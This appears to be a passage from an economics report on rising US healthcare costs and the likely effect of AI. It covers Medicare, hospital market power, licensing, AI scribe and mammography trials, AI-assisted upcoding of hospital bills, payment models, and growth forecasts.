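The experiment could not show what happens when a whole market gains insurance at once, because a few thousand volunteers spread over several places don't give a hospital a reason to build a cardiac unit. Amy Finkelstein's *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (2007) studied Medicare, which insured nearly everyone over 65 when it began in 1966. Coverage rose most in regions where few older people had been insured before. By comparing these regions with others, Finkelstein estimated that Medicare raised hospital spending by 37 percent in its first five years, more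 than six times what the results for individuals would have predicted. She also found signs that, in response to Medicare, new hospitals had opened and hospitals had adopted new equipment.

From this, Finkelstein calculated that the spread of insurance may explain about half of the growth in real health spending per person between 1950 and 1990. She presents this as a rough estimate, which extrapolates from hospitals in the late 1960s to all care over forty years. If insurance encourages hospitals and inventors to develop expensive treatments, spending on those treatments is due to both insurance and technology, so the growth can't be divided neatly into separate causes.

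But insurance doesn't always raise wages. Germany introduced universal insurance for long-term care in 1995. *Health Insurance as Economic Stimulus?* reports that where the insured share of patients rose by 10 percentage points, the number of nursing-home workers rose by 12 percent but their wages did not. Unemployed people could take these jobs fairly quickly. Becoming a surgeon takes much longer, so the same increase in demand could raise doctors' pay.

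### Market power, paperwork and licences

A hospital without rivals can charge more. *The Price Ain't Right?* by Zack Cooper, Stuart Craig and colleagues (2019) used insurance claims from people insured through an employer and found that hospitals with a local monopoly charged 12 percent more than hospitals in areas with at least four competitors. When hospitals less than five miles apart merged, their prices rose by more than 6 percent.

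These are large sums of money, but a 12 percent difference can't explain much of the threefold rise in real prices since 1950. The timing doesn't fit either. Helland and Tabarrok point out that real spending per person grew 6.2 percent a year in the 1960s and less than 2 percent in recent years, so growth slowed while complaints about hospital monopolies increased. (They dismiss malpractice suits for a similar reason. Payments to patients came to about $4 billion in 2017, or 0.12 percent of health spending, and limits on lawsuits would save perhaps 0.5 percent in total.)

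Healthcare administration is expensive in the United States too. Each doctor in an office practice needs 2.2 administrative workers, about twice as many as in Canada. But Helland and Tabarrok argue that administration cannot explain the growth in spending. Suppose that administration accounted for $100 of the $1,000 that the country spent on healthcare per person in 1950, and that the other $900 has since doubled to $1,800. For the total to reach today's $10,000, administration would have to cost $8,200, an absurd 82 percent of all health spending.

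By this arithmetic, administration can't be the main cause, but it could still be an important one. If its share of health spending rose from 10 to 25 percent, which is within the range of published estimates, administrative spending rose from $100 to $2,500 a person. That rise would account for more than a quarter of the total increase.

Licensing also raises prices by reserving work for doctors. Some American states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision, and others don't. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Morris Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign that they made care safer, as measured by infant deaths and malpractice insurance premiums. The price of one service is limited evidence about medicine as a whole,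 but a check-up is the kind of simple task for which the rules are easiest to relax.

### Did government amplify the Baumol effect?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Tabarrok's, accepts nearly all the book's facts but not its conclusion. In a review on Econlib, he argues that governments greatly amplified the Baumol effect by paying for so much healthcare while limiting who may provide it. If patients paid the full cost themselves, he writes, prices "could easily fall by 50% or more".

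Tabarrok answered in *SlateStarCodex and Caplan on 'Why Are the Prices So Damn High?'* (2019), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that governments also regulate car makers heavily, yet cars got cheaper. Regulation may raise all prices, but when he and Helland compared industries, they found no link between increases in regulation and increases in prices. He had also told Caplan that health prices did not start growing much faster after Medicare began.

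Caplan replies that a fixed rule can still make prices rise. Suppose a country licenses only 1,000 surgeons. The limit has no effect while patients need 900. But as people get richer and want more operations, patients come to need more than 1,000, and surgeons' pay rises every year under the same rule. A statistician who looked only for *new* regulation would miss the cause. Caplan adds that immigration law restricts labour more than machines, so it raises prices most in industries that rely on labour. He would also compare price increases with the share of each industry's revenue that comes from government, which Helland and Tabarrok did not do.

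Caplan's logic is right, and it weakens the regulation test considerably, but he gives no data for his estimate of 50 percent. The income table suggests a smaller effect through doctors' pay. If doctors' incomes had doubled, as lawyers' did, instead of tripling, doctors would now earn a third less. Their pay is 20 percent of health spending, so total spending would be about 7 percent lower. Similar savings on nurses would add to this. Without public funding, people would also buy less care, but that saving would come from quantity, and Caplan's claim is about price.

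Even a 50 percent cut would be a one-time drop. If the real price of healthcare then kept rising by 1.7 percent a year, roughly its average rate between 1950 and 2016, it would return to its original level after about 41 years. Caplan would say that the price need not keep rising, since patients who paid for their own care would keep pushing providers to find cheaper methods. Some patients already pay for their own care, so we can test this claim.

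### Care that patients pay for themselves

Insurance rarely covers cosmetic surgery. The economist Scott Sumner, also writing on Econlib, cites figures that Mark Perry collected for 1998 to 2016. The price of cosmetic surgery rose 32 percent over that period while consumer prices in general rose 47 percent, so its real price fell by about 10 percent. Sumner found this surprising, because plastic surgeons need the same long training and licences as other surgeons. Since cosmetic patients usually pay for themselves, he suspects that subsidies raise the price of care as well as the amount.

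Official health prices rose about 9 percent in real terms between 2000 and 2017, so cosmetic surgery became roughly a fifth cheaper relative to healthcare as a whole over about the same period. This supports Caplan on the direction of the difference, but so far it does not support his figure of 50 percent.

The other favourite example is laser eye surgery, which the economist David Henderson, in a comment on Caplan's reply, says he always uses to show what happens when insurance covers little of a procedure. Another reader says its price has fallen for 20 years. But it is a poor test of the two theories, because both predict a falling price. Caplan would stress that patients pay and compare prices. Baumol would also expect the price to fall, because a laser does most of the surgery in a few minutes and so replaces much of the surgeon's time.

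Both procedures are also easier to shop for than most care. They are fairly standard, and the patients are healthy and can wait or decline, unlike someone with chest pains. The incentive to compare prices could therefore hold down the cost of planned operations, scans and dental work without doing much to the cost of emergency or cancer care.

Pet care is harder for Caplan to explain. Few American pet owners have insurance, and the government pays almost none of their vet bills. Yet Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Atul Gupta (2017), in *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?*, found that spending on pet care also grew quickly as a share of GDP over two decades, that the number of people working in it rose rapidly, and that owners spent heavily at the end of an animal's life. Vets' real incomes doubled after 1960, rising about as much as dentists'. Sumner replies that licensing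 keeps vets scarce. That may be true, but licensing is a separate cause from who pays, and new treatments and richer owners seem to explain the growth at least as well.

These cases suggest that having patients pay directly holds down the price of a standard procedure. Total spending could still grow, because patients who spend their own money also buy new treatments when they can afford them.

### What automation could remove, and what it could make worse

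Of the causes of rising healthcare costs, automation most directly addresses the cost of skilled labour. Helland and Tabarrok expect the Baumol effect to fade as machines get better at replacing people, and name automated diagnosis as a promising start. They also argue that more programmers and engineers would make medical care cheaper, because industries compete for the same talented people. AI that did the work of programmers and engineers might have a similar effect, because people who could no longer earn as much in those jobs would find medicine more attractive. But this would work only if medical schools and licensing boards let more of them in.

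Administration looks even easier to automate, since much of it is moving information between insurers and hospitals. The saving could be large but would come only once. In 2002 the United States spent about $620 more per person on administration than Canada did, roughly a tenth of American health spending. If automation eliminated that difference and real spending per person then grew by 2 percent a year, spending would return to its old level in a little over five years. The saving could also be smaller, because insurers and hospitals can both use software to dispute the same bills.

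Some savings depend on better decisions rather than fewer workers. Rates of spinal surgery vary sixfold across the United States, and differences between patients explain only a tenth of the variation. When doctors at Virginia Mason, a health system in Seattle, standardised back pain treatment around evidence-based methods, the cost per case fell by 55 percent and patients were more satisfied. Software that helped other doctors do the same could save a lot of money if hospitals that are paid per operation were willing to perform fewer operations.

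Automation would not change market power or licensing. A hospital with no competitor nearby can halve its costs without lowering its prices, and a law requiring a doctor's signature would still apply even when software makes the right decision. Caplan expects healthcare to change only modestly, partly for this reason and partly because publicly funded organisations have little incentive to cut costs. Tabarrok is more hopeful, though he doesn't expect the long rise in relative prices to reverse until robots and AI raise productivity faster in services than in manufacturing.

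AI could strengthen two of these causes. If it makes people much richer, they will probably want to spend more on their health, and under Hall and Jones's assumptions they would want to spend a larger share of their income on it. If AI speeds up medical research, it will also give doctors more treatments to offer. A drug that replaces years of nursing care would lower spending, but one that gives patients with a currently untreatable disease two more years of life would raise it, even if robots made the drug for almost nothing. Those patients would need care for other illnesses during the extra years.

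## Trials and billing data on AI now used in healthcare

AI note-taking saves many doctors some minutes a day, and in Sweden AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers with far fewer readings. But hardly any trials have measured what patients or insurers paid. The main evidence on payments comes from American insurers, whose data suggest AI has so far made some hospital care more expensive. However, insurers have a stake in that conclusion and can't see directly which bills were written with AI.

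### AI that writes the notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA Health, a hospital group in Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes or keep their usual routine. Over about 72,000 visits, doctors using Nabla's scribe spent nearly 10 percent less time on notes than the control group, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The other scribe, made by Microsoft, did not clearly save time, but doctors found their work less taxing with either one. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports that the scribes also made clinically significant errors, which doctors had to correct.

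UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, in which 66 doctors and other practitioners received an AI scribe in three randomly chosen waves, with those still waiting as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners with the scribe spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less a day on documentation and felt less exhausted.

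Evidence from outside these trials is mixed. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, calls the time savings "modest" in a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues. RheumNow reports that the users also fitted in about half an extra visit a week. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the studies of documentation time and found a small average saving, but the margin of error was so wide that the scribes could save no time or even add to it.

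Doctors' own impressions are a poor guide to how much time AI scribes save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors believed they were saving hours every week. Computer records showed a reduction in time spent on notes of 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour a week, and that figure covers only the heaviest users.

The lowest estimate is a saving of about two hours per doctor *a year*. It appears in *Administrative AI* (April 2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology. The figure comes from an account of 2.5 million uses of scribes, so it probably includes many doctors who seldom used theirs.

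Even saving doctors 22 minutes a day would reduce US health spending very little. That is about 4 percent of a nine-hour day, and doctors' own earnings make up only about 8 or 9 percent of spending. (The often-quoted share of about a fifth also covers their staff, rent and other practice costs.) If every doctor saved that much time and passed on its full value, spending would fall once, by about 0.35 percent, not counting the cost of the software. But doctors don't have to pass it on. They can go home earlier or see another patient, for whom the insurer pays the usual fee. These trials measured time and doctors' wellbeing but not patients' health or the price of care, and the UCLA researchers call for studies of quality and cost, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

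### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one radiologist read the rest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 105,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or ordinary screening. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44 percent. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and produced hardly any more false alarms.

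Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a better test is how many cancers the screening missed. In 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the control group. Replacing most second readings with software therefore doesn't seem to have caused more cancers to be missed. It will take much longer to find out whether fewer women die.

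MASAI measured workload and health, but not cost. A radiologist can read perhaps 50 screening mammograms an hour. At that speed and an assumed cost of $200 an hour, the 48,000 readings saved would be worth less than $4 per woman screened, before subtracting the cost of the software. The time saved may matter more than the money if there are too few radiologists for other patients.

Much of this may not carry over to the United States. Swedish regions run screening from public budgets, so a region that needs fewer readings keeps the savings. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. AI would add an expense there unless it replaced the single reading or made it much faster.

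### AI that advises or replaces a clinician

The Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health tried a tool, built on OpenAI's models, that checks the patient's record during a visit and warns the clinician of likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits, some with the tool and some without. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. Patients were not clearly more likely to feel better afterwards. OpenAI took part in the study, which examined the quality of care, not its price.

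High blood pressure is a promising condition for AI to treat more independently, because its treatments are well established and patients can measure the result at home. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) cites randomised trials in which software helped doctors follow treatment guidelines and lower patients' blood pressure, but one of those trials dates from 2008, so it is weak evidence about current AI. PHTI also cites a pilot of software that coaches patients on its own, in which blood pressure fell over 24 weeks. The pilot had no comparison group, and blood pressure often falls in such studies even without treatment, because people tend to join when their readings are unusually high.

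In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the list excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch.

That is one of the few public prices for medical work that AI does alone, and it is far below the cost of a visit. But many doctors already renew prescriptions between visits without charging, so the saving depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. The pilot also had no control group, so it can't show whether patients end up healthier or spend less overall.

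### How one more diagnosis raises a hospital bill

American insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the diagnoses the hospital reports.

1. The hospital reports the main reason for the stay and any operation. Together these put the stay in a diagnosis-related group, such as births without surgery.
2. The hospital adds secondary diagnoses, meaning any other conditions the patient had.
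3. If one of these counts as a complication, the stay moves to a higher-paying tier of the group. A major complication moves it higher still.
4. The insurer multiplies a base rate by the weight of that tier.

With an invented base rate of $10,000 and invented weights, a birth might pay as follows:

| Tier | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | 0.7 | $7,000 |
| Complication | 0.9 | $9,000 |
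| Major complication | 1.2 | $12,000 |

Suppose a woman loses some blood while giving birth, and a test the next morning shows a low red blood cell count. She feels well, and her doctor recommends iron tablets. Without AI, nobody records a diagnosis, and her insurer pays the hospital $7,000. If AI software scans the test results and suggests "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", and the doctor accepts it, the insurer pays $9,000, or 29 percent more, for the same care.

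Doctors' visits have a similar scale, with five levels of complexity, and fuller notes can justify a higher level. After one hospital group introduced a scribe, level 5 visits rose by 5 percent and level 4 visits by 7 percent among established patients, which brought in an average of $1,004 more per practitioner per month, as PHTI reports. That is about $12,000 a year. (The figure comes from a report that the scribe's maker hosts on its website, and the company may well have chosen a customer with good results.)

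The new diagnosis may be correct. If the woman did have anaemia, the old bill left it out, and LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling the software say it corrects years of under-documentation. But insurers pay more for patients with complications because those patients usually need more care. When hospitals start reporting mild cases they used to ignore, insurers pay the rate for sicker patients until somebody recalculates the weights, so even accurate coding can make the same treatment more expensive for whoever pays the premium.

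It can also make the price increase hard to see in official statistics. In the example, the payment for each tier stayed the same, so an index that follows each tier would show no inflation, and the statistics would record more complex care instead. Part of the recent spending growth that CMS attributes to changes in the kinds of care people receive could therefore come from higher coding intensity, meaning more severe and complex diagnoses on bills for the same treatment.

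### The insurers' estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans. Its data company studied hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) found that the share of stays with a complication rose at most hospitals but much faster at a tenth of them. For births, they then compared diagnoses of anaemia with blood transfusions, a treatment that claims record reliably.

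| | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births with an anaemia diagnosis, hospitals where it grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with a transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Births with an anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Births with a transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

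At the invented rates above, the increase from 4.0 to 12.3 percent would raise the average payment for a birth by about 2.3 percent. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that this one diagnosis added $22 million to spending on births during the study period. Across all conditions, hospital costs per member rose about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and they attribute 1.8 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to coding without a matching increase in care.

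The association gave much larger totals in a March 2026 press release, saying that about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to" more aggressive, AI-enabled coding nationwide. The release doesn't explain how the association calculated these totals or how many years they cover. HFMA (2026), a group of healthcare finance managers, describes them as covering about three years.

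In September 2026 the association published a new estimate. The rise in complex diagnoses, it said, appears to have cost its own plans $942 million between 2023 and 2025. About $650 million of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved patients into higher-paying groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery, which hospitals reported more often without giving more transfusions. (The September figure overlaps with the March totals, so the two shouldn't be added together.)

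The $2.3 billion in the March release is less than 0.05 percent of one year's US health spending, and the $942 million is about $8 for each person the association's plans insure. Even if AI caused all of this spending, AI coding would explain very little of why American healthcare is expensive. The bigger concern is that spending could grow if other hospitals raise their coding as much as the top tenth, which most have not yet done.

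### Did AI cause the increase?

None of these studies observed AI writing a bill. For the March analysis, described in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association started with hospitals whose use of AI had been publicly announced by the hospital or a software company, then looked for others with the same billing patterns. This method is partly circular, because a hospital can look like an AI user just because its coding rose. The association also makes a more direct comparison: one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, while the rating of others in the state rose 0.9 percent. But that is a single hospital, and nothing indicates that it was typical.

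The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. In the fastest-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays had reached 54.2 percent by the end of 2023, and more than half of the total rise had already happened. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline period before significant AI adoption. They also cite studies that found coding intensity rising between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding. AI may have sped up a trend that had other causes, such as hospitals hiring consultants or training staff to document more.

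Transfusions are also an imperfect measure of need. Doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, so a hospital that starts recording mild cases correctly would report more anaemia without many more transfusions. The hospitals with the fastest growth also started at about half the rate of the others, which suggests some were under-reporting at first. But catching up can't explain why they ended well above the others.

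The strongest evidence of wrong coding is an audit by one Blue Cross plan. It examined births at a hospital group where anaemia diagnoses had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of births in two years, and fewer than 20 percent of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain that. But the plan picked the group as an extreme case, and it would save money if the diagnoses were wrong.

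The American Hospital Association rejects the accusation in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Coding rules have also changed, and clinicians remain legally responsible for the codes. The association also says that insurers themselves exaggerate how sick their members are when this raises their payments from Medicare, and cites an official estimate of $40 billion in overpayments.

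Ageing and the move to outpatient clinics are plausible reasons for a slow rise across all hospitals, but they can't explain why anaemia among women giving birth tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others. The association's main statistic, a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, is also weak evidence that patients are sicker. The association calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are, but it is the average weight of the groups to which hospitals assign their patients. It therefore rises when hospitals assign patients to higher-weighted groups, whether or not anyone is sicker. The charge against insurers seems fair, but it doesn't show that hospitals code correctly.

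Razia Hashmi, who is in charge of clinical affairs at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, said there may be "an element of correct coding", but she thought upcoding, or exaggerated coding, more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Her colleague Luke Chalker told CNBC that several factors contribute. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee does not think that doctors are miscoding on purpose. It seems likely that coding rose faster than care did and that AI contributed, but nobody has measured how much. A study would need the date each hospital switched the software on, and ideally hospitals would do so in random order, as in the scribe trials.

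### Software on both sides of the bill

Nearly 70 percent of health plans surveyed by the consultancy PwC put AI documentation and coding among the top three trends raising their costs for the next year (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Some insurers now use algorithms to reduce payments for visits that look too complex. According to the PHTI report, across-the-board cuts hurt practices that never bought the AI software, which are more often small, rural and independent.

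A similar contest is under way over prior authorisation, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30. AI can both write and review the requests, which makes each round cheaper. But participants at a PHTI workshop in January described "bot wars", in which automated systems send each other more and more messages. If AI halves the cost of a round from $70 to $35 but the average request then takes two rounds instead of one, the total is still $70. PHTI has so far found no evidence that AI has lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the software is included.

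Administration is one of the older reasons for high American healthcare costs. It is partly a dispute over money, and making that dispute cheaper to carry on doesn't settle it. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, calls it an "administrative arms race" in comments that Bot Mutiny reproduces.

PHTI's conclusions deserve some caution because they rest largely on two workshops with executives, investors and officials who spoke anonymously. They reflect what well-placed people believe more than what anyone has measured. The insurers who took part also stood to gain from lower payments to hospitals.

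### Savings forecasts and results so far

Sahni, Stein, Zemmel and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, estimated that wider use of AI could save 5 to 10 percent of US health spending within five years, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The savings would come from technology that already existed and would not make care worse.

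Companies now expect far smaller savings. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, projects that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Together that is less than 1 percent of the lower forecast, though other companies will have savings too. Part of HCA's figure comes from automating its billing, which may cost insurers money.

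It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since its five years run until about the start of 2028. It also describes what the health system could save if AI were widely adopted. Those savings might not make care cheaper, because a hospital can keep what it saves.

Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, which runs Medicare, expects AI to raise healthcare costs before lowering them. He said in September that it will "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term but that the long-term savings will be worth it (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The data so far fit the predicted rise in costs, but the later savings depend on changes to how Medicare and other insurers pay.

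### Payment rules that would pass savings on

The Peterson institute's October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, argues that AI will make American healthcare more expensive unless payment changes. Most insurers pay a fee for each visit or procedure. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) reports that uses of AI that raise billing have spread fastest because they earn money immediately and need no regulator's approval. There is often no way to get paid for AI that treats patients. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) summarizes the report's complaint as administrative AI "accelerating broken processes".

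A hypothetical example shows why the payment rule matters. A medical practice sees a patient with high blood pressure four times a year. Each visit costs the practice $80, and the insurer pays it $100. AI then cuts the practice's cost to $30 a visit.

| Payment rule | Insurer pays before AI | Insurer pays after AI | Practice's cost after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a visit, and the practice adds two visits | $400 | $600 | $180 |
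| $400 a year per patient | $400 | $400 | $120 |
| A yearly sum that the insurer lowers as costs fall | $400 | $200 | $120 |

Under the first rule, making visits cheaper to provide raises spending, because the practice now earns $70 instead of $20 from each extra visit. A fixed yearly payment (capitation) removes that reason to add visits, but the practice keeps the saving. The price falls only under the third rule, when the insurer cuts the payment.

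Even then, the saving reaches households only if the insurer lowers its premiums. Competition encourages this, and so does a federal rule that requires most insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care and improving its quality.

A practice that expects payment cuts to take the whole saving has no reason to buy the software. PHTI therefore suggests starting with a fairly high rate and reducing it as use grows and evidence comes in. It also wants payment to depend on results, so that nobody gains by running the software on people who don't need it. As a quicker fix for coding, its April report proposes cutting the fees for level 4 and level 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly jumps.

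Paying doctors a fixed amount per patient (capitation) has not been enough to make them keen to adopt new technology either. In a survey of 276 organisations that are partly responsible for their patients' total costs, only a third had adopted digital tools for a common, high-priority chronic condition, and they used the tools alongside ordinary care, not in place of it. Most practices deal with many insurers under different rules, so redesigning care for the few patients on a fixed payment isn't worth the trouble.

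The most relevant test began in July 2026, when Medicare launched a ten-year payment model called ACCESS with more than 150 organisations. It covers conditions such as high blood pressure, back pain and depression. Medicare pays half of a fixed amount upfront and holds back the other half until it sees whether patients improved. Participants can't bill Medicare separately for the same patients. The rates are low, which favours companies that use software for most of the work. Insurers that cover 165 million Americans have promised to offer a similar model by 2028.

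ACCESS has not yet produced results on health or spending. Its low rates are fixed in advance, but it is not yet clear whether companies can deliver good care at those rates, or whether patients will then use less ordinary care, which is more expensive. If patients use the new companies but still see their old doctors as often as before, Medicare will pay for both. The model also suits only conditions with easily measured outcomes, such as high blood pressure. A family doctor who looks after someone with five illnesses can't easily show which treatment helped.

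Some AI care companies are asking Medicare to pay them less. Chris Altchek, who runs Cadence, a company that uses AI and a remote team to manage chronic illness, makes this case with another executive in *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices* (Altchek 2026). Sellers rarely ask for a price cut, and the request suggests that they expect their costs to fall. A lower rate would also suit them commercially, because it could be enough for a highly automated company but may be too low for competitors that employ more nurses.

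## Models and forecasts of what advanced AI would do to prices

Based on today's costs, the prices of food and new houses would fall by roughly half if all the labour behind them became free, and the price of healthcare would fall by a little more. Forecasters disagree far more about when machines could do that much of the work. Their scenarios for economic growth in 2040 range from just over 2 percent a year to at least 30 percent. In the meantime, building data centres for AI may raise some household bills.

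### Today's bills without the labour

Farms received 11.8 cents of each dollar Americans spent on US-produced food in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026). Farms spent 5.1 cents of that on purchases from other industries. The remaining 6.7 cents covered farm wages, taxes, imported inputs and the income of farm owners, so free robot labour on every farm would cut food prices by less than 7 percent.

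Wages and benefits across the whole supply chain came to 54.1 cents of each dollar spent on food, and most of that money goes to people who don't work on farms. When Americans eat out, restaurant staff alone account for 44.2 cents of each dollar. Automating kitchens could therefore lower food prices much more than automating farms. If labour along the whole chain were free, the average household would save about $5,750 of the $10,633 it spends on food in a year.

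*Cost of Constructing a Home* (Lynch 2025), which reports a survey by the National Association of Home Builders, has the best breakdown of house prices. The average new house in the survey sold for $665,298. Construction made up 64.4 percent of the price, the plot 13.7 percent, the builder's profit 11.0 percent, and overhead, sales and finance the rest. The survey doesn't separate wages from materials, so the estimate of the labour share below assumes that labour on site is 40 percent of construction costs and that half the cost of materials and equipment is wages further up the supply chain. It also counts all overhead, marketing and commissions as labour, and leaves permit and connection fees unchanged.

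National health accounts sort spending by type of care, which doesn't reveal the labour share either. In round numbers, with assumed labour shares that include suppliers' wages:

| Type of care | Share of US health spending | Assumed labour share | Saving if labour were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Doctors and clinics | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Drugs from pharmacies | 10% | 20% | 2% |
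| Nursing homes, home care, dentists, insurers and the rest | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Administration cuts across all these types. If it makes up a fifth of spending, the three necessities compare like this:

| | Price fall if one stage were free | Price fall if all labour were free | What would remain of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Farm work: under 7% | 54% | Property income 33%, taxes 7%, imported inputs 6% |
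| New house | Labour on site: 26% | 53% | Materials, energy and equipment 18%, land 14%, profit 11%, fees and finance 4% |
| Healthcare | Administration: 20% | 60% | Drugs, equipment, buildings, energy and profit 40% |

The food figures are reliable, but the others could easily be off by ten percentage points. The house figure also overstates how much automation would lower prices. Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and their plots averaged almost half an acre, which suggests that few were building in crowded cities. Where land makes up half the price, the same assumptions give a fall of 31 percent instead of 53 percent. Where the number of homes can't grow, the saving may go to landowners and the price may not fall at all.

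Free labour would therefore halve food prices about once, whereas Altman's 2021 essay described five halvings in ten years. Robots would also make machines and buildings cheaper, but this would take time because owners replace a warehouse far less often than they pay wages. If half of the property income in the food dollar pays for things that robots could eventually make for nothing, food would end up at about 30 percent of today's price. The remaining price would mostly cover land, natural resources, profit and taxes.

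The price of healthcare falls furthest in these calculations because healthcare uses the most labour. This is the Baumol effect in reverse. The services that got more expensive while wages rose would get cheaper by the most if machines could replace the people who provide them, including nurses and care workers.

### Growth when some tasks stay slow

Nobody expects all labour to become free at once. In a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asked what would happen if the world had infinite software today. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and Jones's answer was that "we'd be just 2% richer". The reason is the weak links, the tasks that production can't do without. The general rule in his work with Christopher Tonetti is:

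output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − share of GDP))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The 2 percent figure uses a σ of 0.5. With their preferred value of 0.3, infinite software adds less than 1 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also apply the rule to all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. If productivity in that work became infinite, output would rise by only 18 percent. But at a σ of 0.75, output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated only from older kinds of machines.

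The 18 percent gain also assumes that office workers who lose their jobs do no other work, because the rule keeps the output of every other task fixed. If they moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is probably too optimistic, since retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, but some of them would move. Builders and care homes would then find it easier to hire, which matters particularly for the necessities.

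These one-off examples leave out the effect of infinite software on research, which it would also speed up. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a simulation in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They ran it with two sets of numbers, one in which machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

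| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people at their tasks | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the fast version, income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can do that, so the date only marks when the model stops making sense. The fast version also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the usual American rate. If the economy began to behave like the computer industry in 2027 rather than 2020, income on the same path would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

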